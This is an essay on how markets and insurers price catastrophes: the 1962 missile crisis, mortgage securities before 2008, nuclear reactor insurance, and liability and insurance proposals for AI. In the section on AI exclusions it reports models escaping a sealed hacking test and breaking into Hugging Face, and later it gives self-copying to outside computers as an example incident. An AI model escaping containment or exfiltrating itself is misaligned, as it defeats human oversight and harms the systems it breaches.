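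Slemrod's later study, *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), used a more direct measure, polls in which Gallup's affiliates asked people how likely they thought a world war was. Slemrod compared the answers with saving in twenty OECD countries from 1981 to 1984. A 10 percent increase in the share of people who thought a world war likely was associated with a net private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower.

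That estimate is implausibly large. The political scientist Bruce Russett and Slemrod report in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* that 52% of Americans in late 1983 put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more, and that by 1989 only 29% did. The question differs a little from the one in the international surveys, but if the estimate applied, this drop in fear should have raised American saving by about nine percentage points of income. Americans saved less of their income in 1989 than in 1983. Other things changed in those years too, but they would have needed a very large effect on saving to hide one of that size. The twenty countries also differ in many ways besides their fear of war, such as their pensions and banks.

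Russett and Slemrod avoided some of these problems by comparing individuals. In telephone surveys from April and October 1990, people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and planned to save less, even after allowing for demographic, economic and psychological differences. This is better evidence that fear affects saving, though some unmeasured trait could make people both more fearful and less inclined to save. Fear of a war with survivors might instead increase saving, since survivors would need the money.

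Even if the effect is real, it measures public fear, which an opinion poll would measure more cheaply, and the public may know little about the danger. John Mueller's *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* found that Americans' expectations of war rose with belligerent talk and fell with conciliatory talk. A household that studied Soviet submarine tactics might plan its spending slightly better, but it could not make a fortune from that knowledge the way a trader can from spotting a tin shortage.

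### Records that only survivors keep

The boss's other reason, that the world never does end, has long been used as investment advice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Dow drops and comebacks in perspective* lists how the Dow Jones index reacted to a dozen major events. The index fell 1.9% after Kennedy's speech, then rose 25.1% in six months. In March 2025, Fortune reported that the market strategist Tom Lee had drawn a parallel with the missile crisis when predicting that stocks would rally if President Trump softened his tariffs.

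Such lists suffer from survivorship bias because they include only crises that people survived to record. Of a thousand worlds identical to ours on 22 October 1962, about 990 would still have stock exchanges and historians if the chance of annihilation was 1 in 100, and about 667 would if it was 1 in 3. In either case, the surviving historians would find the same small fall in share prices followed by a strong recovery, so they could not use those prices to tell how high the chance had been. The rally therefore cannot show that investors were right to disregard annihilation.

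It doesn't follow that the danger was high. The absence of a war is evidence separate from share prices, and an outside observer who learned that a particular world had survived should lean slightly towards the lower risk. Survival has a 99% probability under the lower risk and 67% under the higher, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. Philosophers dispute whether people may reason this way about their own survival, since they could not have observed anything else.

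Catastrophes that destroy a country but leave its records intact are a fairer test of whether markets anticipate disaster, but American lists of catastrophes omit them. Burdekin and Siklos cite research on France and Poland, whose main share indices had fallen by less than 25% from their peaks even though both countries faced extinction as sovereign states. Investors there could have protected their money by moving it abroad, which would not work if the whole world were destroyed.

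### Did investors judge the risk correctly?

In *The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (The Market Monetarist, 2014), Lars Christensen, then chief analyst at Danske Bank, suggested that history books may exaggerate the danger of the crisis. The S&P 500 was flat over the thirteen days of the crisis, whereas he would have expected shares to "drop like a stone" if the world had been on the brink of war. This argument works only for a war that markets would survive, but many investors seem to have had such a war in mind, and they may have been right to think it unlikely.

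Finer tested part of this by comparing companies based in large cities with the rest. Both the public and the government's war planners considered large cities the most likely targets. Investors who feared a war with survivors would have avoided companies based there, while those who expected either no war or total destruction would have had no reason to care where a company was based. On 23 October, shares in companies with headquarters in the ten most populous urban areas fell 0.73 percentage points more than the rest, after allowing for industry and the usual sources of variation in returns. Among the larger half of companies, the gap was 0.99 points. The gap narrowed as the crisis ended, and when Finer assigned the companies to cities at random, one that large rarely appeared.

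So at least some investors were thinking about nuclear destruction. The evidence has weaknesses. Big-city companies tended to do worse whenever the market fell, though 23 October still stands out, and ten companies from states with missile bases and other obvious military targets showed no extra fall. The gap also suggests modest odds of war. If a war would have cost a big-city company 30% more of its value than a company elsewhere, the 0.73-point gap corresponds to an increase of about 2.4 percentage points in the chance of war. If the extra loss was only 10%, because most companies had factories and customers in many places, the increase was about 7 points. Both figures are far below Kennedy's and rather favourable to Christensen.

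Polls suggest greater alarm than the market's small fall does. Finer estimated that people gave a typical nuclear crisis a 9% chance of ending in nuclear war, based on a count of earlier crises and surveys of college graduates, who were more likely than others to own shares. The estimate requires several assumptions, since the polls asked only whether a world war was likely within five years. A 9% chance is consistent with the small fall only if investors minded risk less than finance models usually assume. Otherwise, they underreacted or were less worried than the graduates polled. Fund managers may also have been reluctant to sell, because those who sold their shares before a war that never came would have trailed their competitors. Share prices may also have fallen earlier in the year as relations with Cuba worsened.

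Records of what traders privately believed that week would be the best evidence for deciding between the two readings. Christensen is right about why the market was calm if those who held their shares thought war had a 1% chance. But they may have thought there was a one-in-three chance that everyone would be killed, and held on because selling was pointless, in which case prices would not have reflected the risk they saw. Cashin's story favours the second explanation, since the boss doesn't estimate the odds in either version, but it is one man's recollection of one conversation. A contract on a single nuclear detonation, of the kind that prediction markets now offer, would also have helped, because most traders would have survived such an event and could have been paid.

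It is harder to tell whether investors were right about the danger than whether they were calm, because neither they nor the American government knew some of the most important facts. American intelligence estimated that there were 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were 43,000, and did not know that they had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. At sea, a Soviet submarine captain who believed he was under attack ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The Americans signalled an apology, which another officer, Vasiliy Arkhipov, noticed only by chance.

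## Mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis

A fall in American house prices was much easier for markets to price than nuclear war. Courts and exchanges would survive it, investors traded the assets at risk in huge amounts, and anyone who bet on it could expect to collect. Yet when house prices fell, securities that rating agencies had called almost perfectly safe lost much of their market value, and by September 2008 the insurer AIG was close to bankruptcy. Economists still disagree about how wrong the securities' earlier prices were, and there is evidence that those prices later fell too far.

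### How risky loans became safe-looking bonds

Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the borrowers' payments. They divided these claims into ranked slices, called tranches. Owners of the junior tranches took the first losses, and owners of the senior tranche lost money only after losses had used up the junior ones. Many of the loans were subprime, meaning the borrowers had poor credit records.

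Suppose a pool holds ten mortgages, each with a 5% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The junior slice absorbs the first three defaults, so the senior slice loses money only if four or more loans default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 0.1%, which makes the senior slice about fifty times less likely to take a loss than any single loan in the pool.

But borrowers' fortunes are linked. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, in which each borrower has a 32% chance of defaulting, and that otherwise the chance is only 2%. The average is still 5%, but the senior slice now loses money about 4% of the time, almost always in a slump. A larger pool makes this worse:

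| Chance that the senior slice loses money | 10 mortgages, junior slice absorbs 3 | 1,000 mortgages, junior slice absorbs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent defaults | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 10% chance of a slump | 4% | 9% |

A large pool averages out the bad luck of individual borrowers, so the only thing left to fear is the state of the economy.

Banks then repeated the procedure by pooling middling slices from many mortgage pools and slicing the new pool, which created collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. Suppose a slump has a 10% chance of happening, and each of ten middling slices fails if and only if there is a slump. An analyst who treated the slices as independent would put the chance of four or more failing at 1.3%, but the real chance is 10% because they all fail together. In *The Subprime Panic*, Gorton (2008) describes how every security in this chain depended on house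 prices, while the chain's complexity hid where the risk had gone.

### Were buyers of senior slices underpaid?

In *Why Highly-Rated CDO Tranches are a Bad Bet*, the financial journalist Felix Salmon compares two bonds with the same small chance of default, one that defaults at random and one that defaults only in an economic catastrophe. Investors should prefer the first, because the second fails when the discount factor M is high and they most need the money.

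Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*, argued that investors had ignored whether losses would come in a boom or a depression. Credit ratings don't reflect this timing, only how likely a bond is to default or how much its owner should expect to lose. Investors accepted about the same return on senior slices as on ordinary corporate bonds with the same rating.

They used data on corporate debt, though they expected the reasoning to apply to mortgages too. They studied slices of the CDX index, a pool of credit default swaps on 125 large American companies, from September 2004 to September 2007. A credit default swap is a kind of insurance. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if a borrower defaults.

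To work out what the slices should have paid, they used options on the S&P 500 index to calculate the value of a dollar in a market crash. A put with a strike price of 70 costs slightly more than one with a strike price of 69, and the difference is roughly the price of a contract that pays $1 if the index ends below 69. Repeating this comparison across many strike prices gives the value today of a dollar paid at each future level of the index.

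They then modelled companies whose assets rise and fall partly with the market and partly on their own. A company defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts after five years. They adjusted the model until it reproduced the actual cost of insuring the whole pool. Finally, they simulated how much each slice would lose at each level of the index and multiplied those losses by the value of a dollar at that level.

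According to Coval and colleagues, the slice covering losses between 7% and 10% of the pool should have paid more than three times what it did, and the slice covering losses between 10% and 15% should have paid four times what it did. Investors could have earned four to five times the return on an AAA slice by taking a similar risk with stock options. These slices still looked overpriced when the model ruled out stock market falls of more than 60%. The most junior slice, which bankers called "toxic waste", paid more than the model required.

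### A different calibration

Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang (2012), in *On the Relative Pricing of Long Maturity Index Options*, found this puzzling, because hedge funds and investment banks traded heavily in the CDX market and were also active in stock options. They traced the result to how Coval and colleagues had fitted their model, which matched the cost of insuring the companies for five years but not for shorter periods. When Collin-Dufresne and colleagues built a similar version of their own model, it implied that one year of insurance should cost 1 basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point of the amount insured), compared with a market price of 14 basis points.

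The model's price was too low because company values in it moved gradually, so a healthy company almost never failed within a year. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues added sudden failures of single companies, such as an accounting fraud might cause, and chose their frequency to match the cost of insurance for every period from one to five years. This affects the senior slices because the total cost of insuring the pool is fixed, and attributing more of it to single failures leaves less for collapses in which many companies fail together.

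The table shows the yearly cost, in basis points, of insuring each slice before the crisis. Coval and colleagues' estimates cover only part of the period.

| Losses covered by the slice | Market price | Coval and colleagues | Collin-Dufresne and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3% | 1,496 | 914 | 1,495 |
| 3–7% | 117 | 267 | 78 |
| 7–10% | 28 | 150 | 26 |
| 10–15% | 14 | 87 | 18 |
| 15–30% | 7 | 28 | 12 |
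| 30–100% | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The last row matches automatically because Collin-Dufresne and colleagues set the chance of a catastrophic crash to produce that match. Their model does much better on the other rows, which are a real test. It also uses more of the evidence, but it treats the whole cost of short-term insurance as payment for default risk, when some may be for something else, such as the difficulty of selling the contract.

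Other work also counts against the idea that protection was far too cheap. *Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?* explains the prices of senior slices and stock options together, using a model in which the chance of an economic disaster changes over time. *How Integrated are Credit and Equity Markets?* (2024) finds a mismatch in the opposite direction, though for a different product. Investors who sold options on the CDX index earned considerably more than those who sold options on the stock market.

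If Collin-Dufresne and colleagues are right, prices in two markets were consistent with each other, but traders in both could still have overlooked the same danger. In their model, prices implied a chance of a catastrophic crash that was close to zero for almost all of the period before the crisis and rose to as much as 1% a year during it. Stock option prices alone would not have revealed the change. Adding a catastrophe to the model made almost no difference to the price of any option that traded, because few people trade options that pay only if the market loses more than half its value.

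### Why firms sold insurance against a collapse

Selling insurance on the safest slices brought in small, steady fees. Suppose a firm with $50 million of capital insures $1 billion of these slices for $1 million a year, and each year there is a 1-in-200 chance of a slump that costs $400 million. The average loss is $2 million a year, twice the fee. But the owners can lose only their $50 million, which averages $250,000 a year, so the business is worth $750,000 a year to them. The other $350 million would fall on the firm's customers and other creditors, or on taxpayers if the government stepped in. Owners are shielded from part of the loss in the same way whenever a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes. There is also a 95% chance of no slump for ten years, and the traders can collect a bonus in each of those years.

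Customers ought to refuse insurance from a firm that would go bankrupt just when they needed to claim. They may buy it anyway if they expect a rescue, or if they, like the firm, think they will almost certainly never need to claim.

AIG had insured $78 billion of CDOs, many of them backed by real estate. According to the Lowy Institute, Joseph Cassano, who ran the division responsible, said in August 2007 that it was hard to see AIG "losing one dollar in any of those transactions". *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) puts AIG's eventual losses at more than $30 billion on this insurance and at least $21 billion on mortgage securities bought through its securities-lending business. It also rejects the belief that these securities were "money good", meaning that they would have paid in full if AIG had been able to wait. The government rescued AIG in September 2008, taking on risk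 that the company's creditors would otherwise have borne.

It is hard to tell whether such firms gambled knowingly or misjudged the odds. Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2012), in *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much*, looked at which American banks held these securities. Large banks, which had the most reason to expect a rescue, held more than small ones, but among the large banks holdings did not rise with size. The banks with the largest holdings did not give their top executives stronger incentives to take risks, although no data existed on the pay of ordinary traders. Banks that created such securities held more of them than other banks. Some of these holdings may have been unsold stock, but they still suggest that the people who knew the product best did not think it was dangerous.

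### The cost of being early

Investors who saw the danger could buy the insurance that others were selling. This became easier in 2006 with the launch of the ABX indices, which tracked the cost of insuring sets of subprime bonds. Before then, investors who distrusted these bonds could refuse to buy them but had few ways to profit if the bonds lost value. Gorton credits trading in the ABX with revealing information about subprime bonds.

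Buyers of insurance on mortgage bonds had to be right about when the bonds would default, as well as whether they would. Suppose a fund with $100 million insures $300 million of low-rated mortgage bonds at 2% a year. It pays $6 million a year, so if it starts three years too early, it loses 18% of its capital before the defaults begin. If other investors become more confident in the bonds, the insurance also loses value and the seller may demand cash as security. The fund's clients may then withdraw their money just before the bet pays off.

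In May 2005, rating agencies downgraded the debt of General Motors and Ford. Some investors had bought the most junior slices of corporate debt and bet against the middle slices as a hedge. Coval and colleagues report that the middle slices rose in price and these investors lost heavily, because their models had exaggerated how far trouble in one industry would spread.

*How Might Subprime Issues Unravel?* (Ritholtz, 2007) quotes a June 2007 Bloomberg report that an ABX index of bonds rated BBB−, near the bottom of the ratings, had fallen to a record low of 62.12, where 100 is roughly full value. The previous low was 62.25, on 27 February. Anyone who bought insurance on these bonds at the February low was right about subprime, but paid fees for over three months before the index returned to that level.

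People who doubted the safest securities could bet against them and wait at much lower cost. According to Collin-Dufresne and colleagues, insurance on the safest AAA bonds backed by commercial property cost 2 basis points a year before the crisis, or $20,000 for every $100 million, and later rose to 700 basis points. Demand was weak even at the low price, so most investors must have thought they would never need the insurance, or that the seller could not pay if they did.

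### How far prices fell

Falling ABX prices were a public warning. The BBB− index had lost more than a third of its value six months before Cassano's remark and a year and a half before the rescue of AIG. Mondaq's *Subprime and Synthetic CDOs* shows that the AAA index fell later, with large losses only as 2007 went on.

Prices then seem to have fallen too far. *How to Test the Accuracy of the ABX* (Salmon, 2007) reported that the price of the AAA index in December 2007 implied losses of about 49% on subprime mortgages from 2006, when most Wall Street analysts expected 10% to 15%. For losses to reach 49%, nearly every borrower would have had to default, with lenders recovering half of what they were owed. *The Bear's Lair* (Stanton and Wallace, 2011) concluded that no reasonable assumption about defaults could justify the AAA prices during the crisis. *Market Dynamics among the ABX Index,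 Credit Default Swaps, and Mortgage-Backed Bonds* (Imerman, Mason and colleagues, 2018) disputes that traders were irrational, and argues that differences in information explain why the index, the swaps and the bonds had different prices.

The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig later calculated the bonds' actual losses. AAA subprime securities had lost an average of 0.42% of their principal by December 2013, according to a passage quoted in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018). For all mortgage securities without government backing, NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* gives their figure as about 6.5% of pre-crisis value. These losses might have been larger without the bailouts and the years of very low interest rates that followed. Still, buying a typical AAA subprime bond at full price in 2006 and keeping it was a much smaller mistake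 than selling it in the panic. AIG's CDOs did far worse, as one would expect, because they were made from slices of other securities.

### Did regulation make everyone wrong together?

In *The Worst Regulation in History?*, the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Wladimir Kraus put much of the blame on the government and single out the Recourse Rule, which took effect in the United States in January 2002. Banks have to fund part of their assets with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb the first losses. A bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 of business loans and $4 for every $100 of ordinary mortgages, but the rule required only $1.60 for every $100 of securities rated AA or AAA. The economist Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib, calculates that this made a highly rated security about half a percentage point a year cheaper to fund than a business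 loan, assuming shareholders want a 12% return and lenders want 4%.

Friedman and Kraus report that American banks acquired nearly a quarter of the world's subprime securities in the following five years, and ended up holding proportionally three times as many mortgage securities as other investors. They argue that investors left alone tend to make different mistakes, whereas a regulator's mistake pushes everybody in the same direction. Kling adds Hayek's point about local knowledge. A mortgage underwriter might know that houses in one town were overpriced or that a particular borrower could not repay, but the capital a bank needed depended on a rating that did not reflect this knowledge.

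The rule may also have made the panic worse. When the price of a mortgage security fell, banks had to report the loss, which reduced their capital. When a rating agency then downgraded the security, the rule required banks to hold more capital against it. Banks that were short of capital tried to sell, and prices fell again. This part of the argument holds even if the bonds were going to be repaid, and it fits the evidence that prices fell further than defaults could justify.

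Regulators had not seen the danger either. In October 2005 Ben Bernanke, who soon became head of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that rising house prices "largely reflect strong economic fundamentals". Friedman and Kraus accept that regulators missed the danger, and say the rule could hardly have been better given what regulators knew. The regulators' ignorance supports their case against relying on a central authority, but it also weakens any claim that an unregulated market would have priced the danger correctly. If investors were as ignorant as regulators, removing the rule would have let investors' guesses vary more without making the average guess any better.

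Banks' holdings varied considerably under the rule. Erel and colleagues found that the typical American bank held less than 0.2% of its assets in highly rated slices, while Citigroup held 10.7%, or about $201 billion. The rule applied to both, so it cannot by itself explain the difference, though it may have mattered most to the few banks that found capital especially costly. AIG and two Bear Stearns hedge funds that collapsed in 2007 made the same bet, although they were not banks subject to the rule.

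Regulators could avoid favouring particular assets by requiring the same capital against all of them, which would not depend on a forecast of house prices. But Kling notes that if regulators limit only borrowing, banks can compensate by buying riskier assets, which was one reason regulators had begun to weight assets by risk.

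## Insurance for nuclear reactors and for AI

AIG came close to bankruptcy because it had insured mortgage securities against a collapse it thought would almost certainly never happen. Other insurers cover physical disasters, and their premiums are the most direct price of a particular danger, because they depend on little else, unlike a company's share price. Insurers also employ engineers to inspect what they cover, and lose money when the engineers are wrong. So if any market has gathered knowledge about catastrophes, insurance is a likely place to find it.

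### What insurers need to know

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), researchers have since applied these criteria to cyberattacks, terrorism, pandemics and climate change. For catastrophes, three requirements matter most: a record of past losses, losses that are mostly independent of each other, and a limit to the worst case.

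Insurers need a long record to tell very different risks apart. If a new kind of plant has a 3% chance of a disaster every year, there is still a 54% chance that it runs for twenty years without one. An insurer looking only at those twenty years could not tell the plant from one that was a hundred times safer.

How much money an insurer has to keep in reserve depends on whether its losses are independent. Suppose it covers 10,000 houses worth $300,000 each, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a given year. If the fires are independent, the insurer should expect about ten a year, costing $3 million, and will almost never see more than twenty. Now suppose the only danger is a wildfire that burns all 10,000 houses once in a thousand years. The average loss is still $3 million a year, but the insurer needs $3 billion available to pay the claims. If investors want an extra 5% a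 year for putting that money at risk, the insurer has to pay them $150 million a year, fifty times the average loss. The premium then mostly reflects the cost of capital, and an outsider who uses it to estimate the probability of a wildfire will greatly overestimate the risk.

If the worst possible loss has no upper bound, no amount of capital can cover it. Insurers therefore cap what each policy pays, so their premiums reflect only the part of a disaster's losses below the cap.

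### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s the American government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but reactors met none of these requirements. Hardly any had operated, so insurers had no accidents to study. There would also be too few reactors for their combined premiums to cover a disaster at one of them. A 1957 government study estimated that a severe accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, but insurers would provide only $60 million of liability cover per reactor.

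Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. It required operators to buy as much liability insurance as the private market would sell, promised up to $500 million of government money on top, and capped everyone's liability at the total. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, so that each company took on only a small share of the risk from any one reactor. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's money with coverage that the operators pay for themselves.

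These are the sums as of July 2025, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*:

| Part of the damage | Who pays | When they pay |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million at a site | Private insurers | Operators pay premiums every year |
| Next $15 billion or so | Operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor | After an accident |
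| Next $750 million | The same operators, up to about $7.9 million more per reactor | After an accident, if a court finds that the rest may not be enough |
| Anything more | Nobody has promised to pay | Congress decides whether to provide relief |

Beyond the first two layers of this scheme, the law commits Congress only to consider the matter, though people often describe the government as the third layer. Other countries have also found private cover too small. The Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, combines at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from all member states jointly, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

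### What a reactor's premium shows

In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, or 0.22% of the $500 million of cover. If every claim were for the full amount and insurers only broke even, the premium would imply one such accident per site about every 450 years. But the premium also has to pay for smaller claims, inspections and a return on capital, so insurers probably think a $500 million accident is considerably rarer.

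The premium doesn't reflect how far the damage could exceed the insurers' $500 million. Suppose insurers think there is a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up the full amount. That adds $250,000 to the premium whether they expect the total damage to be $1 billion or $500 billion. The operators' layer has no advance price, because operators pay only after an accident. Homeowners' premiums don't reflect the danger of a nearby reactor either, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents on the grounds that Price-Anderson covers them.

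American insurers have learned little about larger losses from experience. The worst accident at an American nuclear power station, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurance pools about $71 million, roughly half of the cover then available.

### Whether insurers made reactors safer

Insurance can also improve safety if insurers charge careful operators less or refuse to cover careless ones. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that nuclear insurers did more than set prices. They had so few accidents to learn from that they had to study how one might happen. American Nuclear Insurers sends specialized engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the operators. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a separate insurer owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations,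 which also inspects plants. When one utility's managers ignored warnings, the institute took the warnings to the utility's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

This is reasonable evidence that the inspections mattered, but the insurers' contribution is hard to separate from other influences. The industry feared another Three Mile Island and stricter regulation, and government inspectors were visiting the same plants. Operators also had a financial reason to watch one another, because an accident at one reactor would lead to equal charges for all large reactors (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

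The executives lost their jobs because of information that an inspection report had revealed and premiums had not. Trout thinks that insurers could invest in inspections and research partly because they pooled their capital and did not compete. If so, nuclear insurance is an awkward example for followers of Hayek, who thought that competition revealed hidden facts.

Insurance against cyberattacks has been more competitive and apparently less useful for safety. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security, and may have helped to finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts their criticism and attributes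 the problems to insurers' lack of ways to verify what customers were doing. Nuclear insurers have at least one way to do this, since they can inspect the reactor in person.

### Firms that cannot pay

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed what he called the judgment-proof problem, in which a firm that could never pay in full for a disaster has too little reason to avoid one.

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss and could halve that chance by spending $1 billion. The expected loss to society would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the precaution is worth five times what it costs. But the firm can lose only the $10 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss would fall from $100 million to $50 million, and it will not spend $1 billion for that.

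The gap widens as the possible disaster gets bigger:

| Size of the disaster | What society gains from halving a 1% chance | What the firm gains |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $25 million | $25 million |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $50 million |
| $100 trillion | $500 billion | $50 million |

A richer firm would have a stronger incentive to take the precaution. If it were worth $200 billion, halving the risk would save it $1 billion, just enough to justify the precaution. The largest AI developers are worth more than that, so they are not judgment-proof against every disaster people worry about. But even a firm worth $500 billion would pay at most $2.5 billion for this precaution, however large the disaster.

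Compulsory insurance could solve the problem if insurers had enough money. With full cover for the $1 trillion loss, the firm would pay at least $10 billion in premiums without the precaution and about $5 billion with it, so it would spend the $1 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that private insurers could absorb a catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. With $20 billion of cover, the precaution would lower the premium by only about $100 million. An insurer that promised much more would itself be judgment-proof, as AIG was.

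### Exclusions for generative AI

Until recently, most American companies had insurance for harm caused by AI without asking for it, because their ordinary liability policies did not exclude it. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents still came from such policies. (Trout now works for a company that sells AI insurance.) Most customers therefore paid nothing extra to cover AI risk. Many insurers had not asked how their customers used AI, so we cannot infer from this price that they thought it was safe.

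The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies since 1 January 2026. According to the trade publication Carrier Management, the broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes it for bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or completed work.

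The insurer W.R. Berkley has written an even wider exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* quotes Berkley's definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or other content, and so seems to include a spam filter.

More than 60 insurance groups, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from coverage, according to CSIS. The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. But insurers may not use the exclusions they request. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusion, and one of the people who wrote the standard wording told Carrier Management that he did not know how many insurers were adopting it.

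AI developers also have trouble getting enough cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned about much larger losses in the prospectus for its stock market listing. It said that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The filing also said that insurers may lack the expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

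### A warning, or a reaction to lawsuits?

Some people take all this as a warning from those who would have to pay. The head of cyber insurance at Liberty called Anthropic's statement "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*). Insurers do have a specific reason to worry about AI, because AI losses, like wildfire losses, may not be independent. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, and Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon fears that one provider's mistake could cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

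The worry looked more reasonable after an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment during a test of their hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged the break-in, the parent company of the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision. This is mild evidence of foresight, though AI researchers had been warning publicly about such behaviour for years.

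But ordinary lawsuits and missing data explain more of the retreat. American lawsuits over generative AI increased by 978% between 2021 and 2025. According to Carrier Management, patent claims make up 11.9% of them, copyright claims 11.2%, and privacy violations and similar injuries 10.2%. An insurer that thought extinction from AI was impossible would still have good reason to exclude these claims. One of the three standard exclusions applies only to personal and advertising injury, which has little to do with catastrophes such as engineered pandemics.

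Insurers also say they know little. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 market participants and reported that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". In another survey, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses surveyed by the consultancy Deloitte said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Insurers cannot easily test some of the most capable models, because developers restrict access to them. The broker Gallagher Re concluded that this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Economic theory predicts that cover will shrink when buyers know much more than sellers, even if the danger is modest.

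Anthropic is better informed than the insurers, but its statement describes how large a loss could be without giving a probability. The statement would be true whether the chance of such an incident were one in ten or one in a million. Companies also list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if investors later sue.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two American law professors, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialized market is developing. Some insurers now sell explicit AI cover, with maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. If that market grows, its premiums will be more informative than the exclusions, since an insurer may exclude AI either because it thinks the risk is high or because it has no idea how high it is.

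Premiums and exclusions would provide little information about the risk of human extinction, because insurers have no financial reason to worry about a disaster that leaves nobody to make a claim.

### Compulsory insurance with a cap

Trout's 2024 proposal adapts the nuclear scheme to AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be liable for harm from "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove negligence, and exclusive, so they could sue only the developer. It would also be capped, and developers would have to buy insurance for it.

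Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what developers pay. A cap well above what they own, backed by compulsory insurance, would make them pay more than they would now, even though a cap appears to favor them. Trout also thinks the companies that most underestimate the danger are likely to lead the industry, and that insurance would correct this bias. Their premiums would be based on someone else's estimate of the danger, and they would have to pay them before any accident.

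Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. In the earlier example, $200 billion of cover is just enough to make the precaution worth buying, but that is probably several times what private insurers can provide. Even with that much cover, the premium would be the same whether the possible disaster would cause $200 billion of damage or kill half of humanity.

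The scheme could even increase the risk of extinction. Suppose a change to a model would prevent $1 billion a year in damage from ordinary accidents but add a 1% annual chance of killing everyone. An insurer that considered only the claims it would have to pay would offer a discount for the change.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed solving this problem by collecting damages before an uninsurable disaster happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm of a kind correlated with such a disaster, courts would add punitive damages for the disaster that might have happened.

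Suppose the disaster would cost $100 trillion, and a type of incident, such as a system copying itself to outside computers, happens 10,000 times for each such disaster. Charging developers $10 billion in damages per incident would then make them pay the full expected cost of the disaster in instalments. These payments would fall due while courts and solvent companies still existed, unlike a claim after an extinction. Trout and colleagues grant that insurance for risks correlated with extinction may help to control them, even though nobody can insure extinction itself.

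Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises objections to Weil's plan. The plan would use punitive damages in a new way and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Suitable warning incidents may be hard to find, and juries would estimate the correlations inconsistently. Developers might also get more for their money from good lawyers than from safety research.

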